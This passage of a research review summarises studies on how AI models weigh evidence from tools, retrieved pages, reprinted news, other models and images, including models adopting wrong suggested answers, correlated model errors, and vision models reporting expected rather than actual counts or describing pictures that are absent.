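Kawada and Kellis turn this into a threshold for how reliable a source has to be. Let G be the model's accuracy without the source, P₊ its accuracy when the source is right and P₋ its accuracy when the source is wrong. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with it is rP₊ + (1 − r)P₋. Setting this equal to G and solving for r gives the break-even reliability:

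(G − P₋)/(P₊ − P₋)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak model is right 20% of the time alone, 90% with a correct hint and 15% with a wrong one. Hints improve its accuracy if their source is right more than about 7% of the time, so almost any source would help it. A strong model that is right 90% of the time alone, 98% with a correct hint and 30% with a wrong one has a break-even point of about 88%. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise the weak model's accuracy from 20% to 75% and lower the strong model's from 90% to about 84%.

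On questions that the models got right about a tenth of the time, eight of the nine models did better with a source that always gave near misses than with no source. The measured threshold rose with the models' own accuracy. In five models it passed 100% at some level of accuracy, which means that even a correct suggestion made them less accurate on those questions.

A Bayesian reader who understood the source correctly would never lose accuracy on average from extra information, because they could always ignore it. The losses here, which reached 26 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, show that the models misjudged the source, their own ability, or both.

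This is not a reason to switch sources off. For a near-miss source that is right 80% of the time, Kawada and Kellis compared always consulting it, never consulting it, and the ideal policy of consulting it only when it would help. Over an even spread of questions from hard to easy, accuracy was at most 9.5 percentage points below the ideal when the model always consulted the source, and 18 to 35 points below when it never did. A model that could estimate when its own answer was likely to be right could close much of the gap between always consulting and the ideal.

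### Answers that models reject and then use

A model could avoid many of these errors by checking the suggested answer. Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles because they are hard to solve but easy to check. Each puzzle has 8 to 14 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x1 is true, or x4 is true, or x6 is true". A solution has to meet every condition. Finding one may take a long search, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the list.

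When the researchers supplied an assignment that broke at least one condition, each of the twelve models gave it as its own answer in 93% to 100% of trials. But when they asked the models to check such assignments and let them write out their working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of them and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 faulty assignments in the checking task but adopted all of them in the use task.

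The rejection and the adoption happened in separate conversations, so Qwen3-32B could not see the rejection while it was solving the puzzle. It was able to find the fault but did not use that ability when asked for a solution.

The comparison between checking and solving is also uneven, because the models could write out their working while checking but had to answer at once when solving. When Kawada and Kellis asked for a one-word verdict on a whole assignment, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at telling good assignments from bad, even though most could judge single conditions. In the tool version of the puzzle, the model was told to find an assignment "using the tool", so adopting the tool's output was partly following instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral-3B adopted 99.0% of faulty assignments from a user and 99.8% of those from a tool.

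In physics and biology, the researchers also ran a version of the use task that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working, which gives a better idea of what happens when a model has room to think. Ten of the twelve models typically used 33 tokens or fewer, which is hardly enough to check a circuit. Gemma-4-31B used more. On circuit problems, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply immediately. With working allowed, it adopted 45% in the third of trials with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

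Checking can therefore determine the answer if the model does it before answering. Current models often reason at length before they reply, so the gap between checking and use may be narrower for them. The study doesn't show by how much, because its main trials didn't allow such reasoning.

The gap also varied by task. In physics and biology, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected as checkers, counting only tasks where their checking was informative. Some models did much better on family trees, where the task is to assign genes to relatives in a way that is consistent with inheritance. Gemma-4-31B adopted only 18% of the wrong assignments it had rejected and replaced 80% of them with its own solution.

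Kawada and Kellis also looked for the missing check inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether a suggested sum had the right last digit. It was right 84% of the time for Llama and 75% for Gemma, where guessing would give about half. They then altered the activity along the direction the classifier used. The share of suggested answers that Gemma accepted rose from 37% to 53% across the range of alterations, while Llama's hardly changed. Llama's activity contained the information at least as clearly as Gemma's, but it had little or no effect on Llama's answers.

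Asking a model whether it checked a tool's result is a weak test of whether it did, because its verdict may simply match the answer it has already given. In a test of 60 questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a wrong suggested value correct 58 times before it answered. When researchers altered its internal state so that it no longer adopted the value, its verdict before answering stayed the same, but after answering it called all 60 values incorrect.

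### When a second message arrives

Evidence often comes in several pieces, and the equation makes a prediction about that too. The odds after the first message become the starting odds for the second, and the model discounts them again. With a prior weight of w and two pushes, φ₁ and φ₂, the final log-odds are

w²S + wφ₁ + φ₂

Two agreeing messages can make an absurd answer nearly certain. In the invented case from before, the weight is 0.4 and a wrong answer starts at −20. One message with a push of 7 brings it to 0.4 × −20 + 7, which is −1. A second brings it to 0.4 × −1 + 7, which is 6.6, or a probability of about 99.9%. With a weight of one, the same two messages would move the answer from −20 to −13 to −6, a probability of only about 0.25%.

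The second message moves the low-weight model by 7.6, much less than the first, which moved it by 19. In the equation, this happens even when the two sources are independent, because the model discounts what it learned from the first message along with everything else. The smaller shift therefore doesn't show that the model is allowing for a connection between the sources.

The order of messages matters for the same reason. Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.4 on its existing preference and starts with no preference between 137 and 127. A tool pushes towards 137 by 10, then a user pushes towards 127 by 7. The result is 0.4 × 10 − 7, or −3, which favours 127. If the user speaks first, the result is 0.4 × −7 + 10, or 7.2, which strongly favours 137. Under Bayes' rule, two independent messages give +3 in either order.

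Kawada and Kellis tested these predictions on 300 arithmetic questions per model. The effect of a second message depended on the odds after the first message and hardly at all on the original odds. When the second message agreed with the first, its effect was 39% to 71% smaller than the first one's, compared with the 47% to 91% reduction the equation predicted. Later messages had more influence, as predicted, but the advantage was smaller than a single fixed weight would imply.

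Exact repeats were an exception to this pattern. Most models largely ignored an exact repeat of a tool message, as a Bayesian would. They did take account of a second message that gave the same number in a different form, which is reasonable only if the user worked out the number separately rather than reading it from the same calculator.

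## Whether the sources are independent of the model and of one another

A retrieved page can repeat what the model learned in training or copy another page already in the context. Neither kind of overlap is usually visible in the text, so researchers have measured them by controlling what models train on and by comparing large samples of pages.

### Pages the model has already read

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so many of the pages a web search returns are ones the model has already processed. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured how useful such pages are. They trained models with five amounts of computation on a set of public text collections, then let each model search the same collections while it answered questions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from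 law to physics, increased in all five cases. The most heavily trained model's score rose from 76.3% to 81.9%. Without search, matching these gains would have taken almost five times as much training computation on average, and 2.9 times as much for the most heavily trained model. Removing documents that shared wording with the test questions made little difference.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on part of a web collection and held the rest back. They then had each model search either the part it had trained on or the part it had not, and measured how much the retrieved text raised the probability of the correct answer. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, text they had trained on provided 72% to 92% of the gain that new text did. The advantage of new text was largest in lightly trained models and almost disappeared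 in heavily trained ones.

These results measure usefulness rather than independence, so they don't show that overlap with training data hardly matters. Rereading a page can restore details that the weights lost, but it can't expose a mistake that the model learned from that page, and neither study planted such mistakes. The held-back text came from the same web collection, so it probably repeated many of the same facts and mistakes, which may be one reason it added so little.

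### Pages that models wrote, and search systems that favour them

A page can also depend on a model because a model wrote it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year.

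Programs that detect text written by language models sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss model writing. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and estimated how often each wrongly flagged human writing, partly from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models. They then corrected the figures for later pages, allowing for error rates that differ by language, text length and type of site.

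The text is less common on widely linked sites. Its share was 11.6% on the most linked sites, such as Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 27.5% on the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore return less of this text than its share of the web suggests. For news, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

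These figures describe the origin of a page's wording, which may differ from the origin of its facts. If a town council asks a model to tidy up a notice about a road closure, the closure date still comes from the council. If a website asks a model to write a history of the town, the facts may come from the model's weights, and a model that later retrieves the page is reading something close to what it would have generated itself. The 24% includes both kinds of page but leaves out pages where a person took a fact from a chatbot and reworded it.

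Some search systems also rank model-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues reported this in 2024 and called it source bias. Researchers initially attributed it to design similarities between these search systems and language models, or to the systems' tendency to rank predictable text higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace much of the bias to the examples used to train the systems. They tested 13 systems on 14 collections in which human passages had model-written counterparts, and recorded which kind filled the top five places, giving higher places more weight.

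Five of the systems were trained on large sets of passages labelled as relevant or not relevant to a query. All five tended to rank model-written text above human text on all 14 collections, and the difference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations of system and collection. Model-written passages took between 50.5% and 67% of the weighted top five places. Results for the other eight systems were mixed, and some strongly favoured human text.

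Huang and colleagues then trained three of the other systems on the labelled examples, and all three ranked model-written text higher than before. In one system, the human share of the top places on one collection fell from 69% to 47%. This is probably because the passages labelled relevant were more fluent, on average, than the rest of the collection. Model-written passages are also more fluent on average than human ones, so a system that learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will favour them. Fluency explains little of any single ranking, since its correlation with the systems' scores was about 0.02 to 0.03. But in the systems' internal representations, the shift from irrelevant to relevant passages was similar in direction to the shift from human to model-written ones, and removing that component reduced the bias.

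In this experiment, the preference for model-written passages did not make the evidence worse, because those passages were meant to keep the meaning of the originals. On the open web, model-written and human-written pages may contain different facts. If they do, a search system with this preference would give a model more of the claims that models already make.

### Queries that presume an answer

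A model's search can also return pages that repeat the model's own opinion. In a common technique called query expansion, a model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the search program looks for pages that resemble it. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested this on three sets of claims to verify and found that, on average, it improved the results only when the known correct evidence supported what the model had written. When the passage is wrong, the program looks for pages that support the same mistake.

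Psychologists have studied this habit in people since Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and the participant proposes other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to try 8, 10, 12 and is told that it fits. But the rule is only that the numbers increase. The experimenter's answer is true and external, but its likelihood ratio between the two rules is one, because 8, 10, 12 fits both. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies language models in tasks of this type and locates the bias in how models choose what to test, whereas most earlier work had looked at how they judge evidence they are given.

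*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) follows the effect through a whole search by comparing agents given a wrong answer at the start with agents given none. Both groups have the same question and available documents, and the comparison covers their queries, the pages they open and their final answers. In one example, both agents opened the evidence against the wrong answer but still reached different conclusions, so a starting opinion can matter even when the search finds the right page. The search process also has effects of its own. When models received all the evidence in full without having to search, its order made little detectable difference.

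### Models that make the same mistakes

Model-written pages would be less of a problem if different models made different mistakes, because a page from one company's model could then correct another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested whether they do, using published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

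On the first leaderboard, Helm, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the other, run by Hugging Face, most questions have ten options, and the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

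The chance baseline of one third is too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If most questions had one plausible wrong option, two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the models' agreement comes from shared training. But the cause doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a second model's agreement adds evidence.

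Faulty questions may also inflate the figures. Fang and colleagues estimate that the highest attainable score on MMLU, which both leaderboards draw on, is about 94%, presumably because some of its official answers are wrong. Two models that give the right answer to such a question count as making the same mistake. If a model scores 88%, faulty questions could account for half of its recorded errors, so the problem affects strong models most. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and matching errors.

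How strongly a second model's agreement supports an answer also depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, which the 60% doesn't measure. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and each wrong option were equally likely, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, and agreement would raise the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 to 48 to 1. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, the odds would be about 27 to 1. If they were also both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, the odds would fall to 10 to 1, which is still better than 4 to 1 for one model alone but far lower than if their errors were independent.

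Adding models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model, at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions.

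Models agree on wrong answers more on some questions than on others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from there up to 100%, so on some questions every model gave the same wrong answer, and on others their answers were about as varied as random choice would produce.

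Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement alone can't reveal errors of this kind. Suppose several models are screening papers, and that they can tell papers apart only through some shared representation Z. Let η(Z) be the probability that a paper is good, given everything the representation captures. However many models there are, and however the system combines their verdicts, its error rate is at least

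E[min(η(Z), 1 − η(Z))]

If 30% of the papers in a group are good, but all the papers in it look alike to every model, any verdicts on that group will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The models' outputs would be the same whether 30% or 70% of the group were good, so no measure of their agreement can distinguish the two cases. To find out, someone outside the system has to judge a sample. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts. If the experts also read 192 of the other 800, they could estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, and they would not need a larger sample if the system added more reviewers.

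### Copies in the news

Sources also depend on one another when no model is involved. News outlets have long reprinted agency stories and press releases, and a 2008 study of British national newspapers found that most press articles relied wholly or mainly on such material. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019. A program broke each article into overlapping runs of five words, looked for articles at other outlets that shared most of them, and found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true figure is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the archive, so the search missed many copies.

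In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices. Removing that boilerplate eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers, and showed each claim in one or more reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims that each model called true.

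| Model | One report | Three reprints, different outlets | Three reprints, one outlet | Three different wordings | Three reprints with a one-source note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The relevant measure is how much more often the models accepted a claim after three identical reports than after one. The increase was very large in Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small models. It was not statistically significant in the two Gemini models, partly because Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. Accepting a false claim was not in itself a mistake, because nothing in the prompt distinguished false claims from true ones, and the models accepted both at nearly the same rates.

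The small models' answers also depended on more than the number of reports. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when all three reprints came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. With ten reprints, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three. The prompt's length does not explain the drop in phi4, since phi4 accepted 93% of claims when three reprints appeared among seven unrelated reports.

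People make similar mistakes. In experiments published in 2019 by Enke and Zimmermann, many participants treated overlapping reports as separate evidence, although others corrected for the overlap. The same year, Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that several articles based on one original source persuaded people about as much as articles with separate sources. A model that counts copies as separate evidence may therefore be no worse than many of its users, who then can't be relied on to catch the error.

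### A note that three reports are one source

The last column of the table shows what happened when the prompt added that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many claims as before, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have taken any mention of a shared source as a warning about the claim, rather than as a reason to count the copies as one report. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, so if it had counted three reprints as one report, it should have accepted them about as often. With the note about their shared source, it accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people. When Metales and colleagues showed it three different wordings and labelled them rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, again well below the figure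 for one report. A false note saying that the reprints were independent did not raise acceptance.

The evidence that the one-source note makes the model more cautious, rather than making it count the reprints as one report, is weaker when the model can also answer "Unsure". With that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro called only 11% of the claims true after one report and was unsure about the rest. With the note, it was unsure about all of them, which is much closer to treating the reprints as one report. Some of the gap between 64% and zero may therefore come from forcing the model to choose between true and false when it would otherwise have answered "Unsure".

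Since the note did not affect the small models, Metales and colleagues also tried removing the copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, used a program to group the copies, and showed the model one report from each group. phi4's acceptance of false claims spread by reprints fell from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true ones fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by ten percentage points, because repetition had also increased its acceptance of those. The result for reprints somewhat overstates the benefit, since the researchers had identified those reprints with one of the same detectors used to group the copies.

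Rewritten copies are harder to find. The program that compares runs of words recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Another test measures what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report are missing from the earlier one, since a reporter who has done separate work usually finds something new. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't link two outlets that agree to tell the same lie without copying each other.

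A simple rule such as "believe a claim once two separate sources report it" also fails when reprints go undetected. If a detector recognises each reprint with probability 0.92, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and a single missed copy can pass as a second source. Someone spreading a false story can therefore beat the rule by sending more copies. The rule also blocks every true story that only one outlet has reported. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades search agents using separate checks for whether an answer rests on two or more sources and whether those sources are independent.

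### Why counting each source once can make an answer worse

A model can also discount related reports too much. To test for this, Shao and colleagues gave models reports from two sources of the kind described earlier. Each source issued three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated the starting probability and how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source, so each set of reports had one correct probability.

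Suppose the correlation is 0.3. In the model that Shao and colleagues use, the source itself is then right with probability 0.749, and each report garbles what the source holds with probability 0.199. Three agreeing reports have a likelihood ratio of

(0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³) / (0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³)

which is about 2.87. One report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and 1.86 to the power 1.7 is 2.87, which is how the three come to be worth 1.7 independent reports. The next table does the same for each level of correlation in the study and shows what a reader who began with even odds should conclude from one source's three agreeing reports.

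| Correlation between a source's reports | Independent reports they are worth | Correct probability | Probability if the source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 65% |

Reports from one source should be counted as one only if they are copies. Reports from the same source can also err independently, as in the top row. For example, a weather service might take readings from three separate thermometers, and a reader who counted them as one because they came from the same service would lose two of the three readings.

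Shao and colleagues tested an instruction for models to use only the earliest report from each source. This rule causes a further loss when a source's reports disagree. If two reports are yes and one is no, the no cancels one yes and leaves a likelihood ratio of exactly 0.65/0.35 in favour of yes, whatever the correlation. A reader who keeps only the first report will move the wrong way whenever that report disagrees with the other two. Taking the majority of each source's reports would avoid this and, at zero correlation, would cut the rule's average squared error from 0.045 to 0.019.

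Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case without the instruction. When given it, both followed the rule perfectly. At zero correlation, this raised their average squared distance from the correct probability from almost nothing to 0.044, a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

The instruction had a different effect on models with different baseline behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, and treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. The instruction made its answers about 0.03 worse when the reports were independent and about 0.03 better when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna tended to ignore the reports and repeat the starting probability. It followed the rule in only 165 of 744 cases at zero correlation, but its answers still improved by 0.014 because the instruction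 led it to make some use of the evidence. Whether a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers will improve.

A milder note said that a copy or rewording adds nothing new, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting either too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, with a worst change of 0.0002, but its benefits were mostly small too.

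Opus and Sol needed the figures to give their near-perfect answers. When Shao and colleagues replaced the correlation with a verbal description and left out the related numbers, the two models matched the exact probability in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, down from all 998. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since no reader could recover an exact figure from a verbal description. Retrieved pages seldom come with even a description of how they are related, so a model, or the software around it, has to judge how far they depend on one another from agency credits, shared owners, publication times and repeated mistakes.

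## Images and sensor readings

Nobody writes the pixels of a photograph or the figures in a temperature log, so unlike many web pages, these inputs don't share authors with a model's training text. A picture found online is less reliably independent, because someone may have staged, edited or generated it. A camera or thermometer connected directly to a model is about as independent of the training data as an input can be, but the model's learned expectations can still influence several of the steps between the signal and the answer.

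### From pixels and readings to vectors

In a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, software first cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture 480 pixels on each side, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 900 patches, each described by 768 numbers for the red, green and blue of its 256 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and uses attention to combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch of feathers also reflects the bird around it. Many designs then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Merging them in blocks of four would leave 225 vectors, which the projector converts into the kind the language model uses for words.

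Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, distinguish two ways of building a vision language model. Developers either train a language model on text alone and then attach an image encoder, or train a model on text and images together. Both kinds learn from a great deal of text that describes chickens as having two legs.

That knowledge can affect the answer at more than one stage. If the encoder learned by matching pictures to captions, and captions seldom mention how many legs a chicken has, its vectors may represent the chicken more reliably than the legs. Merging patches can blur a thin leg into the background. The language model may then favour "two" once it recognises a chicken, whatever the patches around the legs contain. Critics are right that the model receives only embeddings from a pretrained encoder, but those embeddings still change when the picture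 does.

A sensor reading written as text bypasses the encoder, so the model receives a figure such as 140 °C exactly and can repeat it without loss. The model's expectations then affect how it interprets the figure, but the program that writes the text may already have averaged away a short spike or dropped a value outside preset limits. A trained encoder can handle a long waveform that would take thousands of tokens to write out, but it may represent unusual shapes poorly if it was trained mostly on ordinary ones.

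### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

Researchers test whether a model reports what is in a picture or what is usually there by altering something familiar. Vo and colleagues added a leg to birds and mammals, a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and rows or columns to game boards. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025 identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time on average, and 76% of their answers were what would have been correct for the unaltered version. They counted the legs of three-legged birds correctly 1% of the time.

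*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on newer models, with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose the right count for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. The majority vote of 25 people was right for 98.9% and 97.5% respectively, though one person would probably do a little worse. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time, compared with about a third if their errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

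The rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress, because the pictures and questions differ from those of 2025. The test also doesn't show what the best current models can do, because it excluded the strongest ones and mostly ran the others with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

The models wrongly gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed from the picture (64% to 67% of pictures) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the models must have got the usual count by recognising the subject in the picture.

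These tests assume that every model expects the same thing. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by first asking each question without the picture. Models often had different expectations, and in earlier tests they could answer more than 15% of the questions correctly without the picture. The paper therefore scored each model only on the questions it had got wrong without the picture. The pictures showed rare but possible scenes, such as a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

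| Model | Right answer once it had the picture | Kept its earlier wrong answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.3% | 42.7% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 21.5% | 72.1% | 6.4% |

The first column is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since with a picture GPT-5.5 correctly answered seven out of ten questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. The second column supports the weak claim, because when GPT-5.5 still answered wrongly with the picture, it repeated its earlier answer 87% of the time.

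For open models, Ma and colleagues also measured how much the picture changed the log-odds of the right answer. The median shift in Qwen3-VL-8B was 10.8, which multiplies the odds by about 50,000. The model could still answer wrongly after a shift that large if it had started out extremely confident in another answer.

In all six open model families that Ma and colleagues studied, the largest model kept its earlier answer less often than the smallest. In one family, the rate fell from 51.5% to 30.0%. These overall figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that larger models are no better at giving up their expectations. That conclusion holds better for particular categories of question, and larger models did worse on some of these.

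### When a wrong count is a failure of sight

A model can also misread a picture even when it has no particular expectation about what the picture shows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The 73% is a share of errors, and each original question had to make at least one of five models fail, so the figure doesn't show how often models misperceive pictures in ordinary use.

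One question is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. General knowledge doesn't supply the answer, so a mistake probably means that the model miscounted the letters or matched a colour to the wrong one. Such mistakes should be spread over many wrong answers, whereas mistakes caused by prior expectations favour the expected answer, which a researcher can predict before showing the model the picture.

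Poor vision and reliance on expectation can be hard to separate, because a model that sees an image poorly should rely more on what it expects. Suppose 99% of birds in pictures have two legs and the rest have three, and a blurred view of one bird is three times as probable if the bird has three legs as if it has two. The odds are then 99 to 3, or 33 to 1, in favour of two legs. Answering "two" would be the right inference from the blurred view even if the bird had three legs, and the error would come from poor vision.

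Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, separated these explanations by placing 16 worked examples before the question. Each example was a different picture with its correct answer, and the set mixed ordinary and altered pictures. The examples contained no information about the new picture, yet they raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The model must already have had access to many of the details it had been getting wrong.

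The examples may also have biased the model toward unusual answers, since its accuracy at counting ordinary animals' legs fell by 6.3 points. But that bias alone isn't enough to choose between three legs and five, so the model also had to use the picture.

In two smaller models, Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention from the final position to the relevant parts of the picture was higher before right answers than before wrong ones, by 35% in one model and 20% in the other. Increasing that attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had been altered. These gains are small and leave most of the errors unexplained.

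If a model's errors come only from poor perception, magnifying the relevant part of an image should help. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and enlarged views alongside altered pictures. The extra views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The instructions stated what is normally true of the pictured subject before asking the question, which made models more likely than usual to answer from expectation.

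People make similar errors when they have to update a picture in their heads. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about how a scene would look after something in it moves. On questions about which object is nearer, people were right only 54% of the time when the movement changed the answer, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. On the test's real photographs, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions.

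Several models looking at one picture can also be wrong together. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, a pilot study by Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), three models agreed on the answers to 192 questions, and 34 of those answers were wrong. The shared answer was correct 86% of the time when the models had marked the same part of the picture as their evidence, and 78% when they hadn't. With so few questions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

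### Answers about missing pictures

Removing the picture shows more directly what a model would have answered without it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without supplying any. Every leading model tested described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, averaged over 20 subjects. Common test instructions raised this rate to 90–100% for most models.

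The same thing happened with medical recordings. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a heart trace that did not exist, and did the same for X-rays, brain scans, tissue slides and skin photographs. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks that need immediate treatment. So if a file fails to upload, the model's answer may look like a genuine and alarming reading.

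Four leading models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding when researchers removed the pictures. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test, beat radiologists by more than ten points on new questions from the same test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examines why scores can stay stable after researchers weaken or remove the visual evidence.

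A model that scores well without the picture may still use the picture when it has one, just as a person who can guess what an exam question is about may still look at the diagram. These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the models, because a good score doesn't establish that the model can see. GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the picture was missing and asked to guess, so researchers who use guessing to remove questions that need no picture will miss some.

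In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace the habit of ignoring pictures to training. They prove that a model that ignores pictures but otherwise predicts as well as possible falls short of the best possible training score by exactly I(A;V|Q), the information the picture V gives about the answer A once the question Q is known. If 99% of the birds in the training pictures have two legs and half the doors are open, a picture gives only about 0.08 bits about how many legs a bird has, but a full bit about whether a door is open. Training therefore rewards looking at the door about twelve times as much as looking at the bird's legs.

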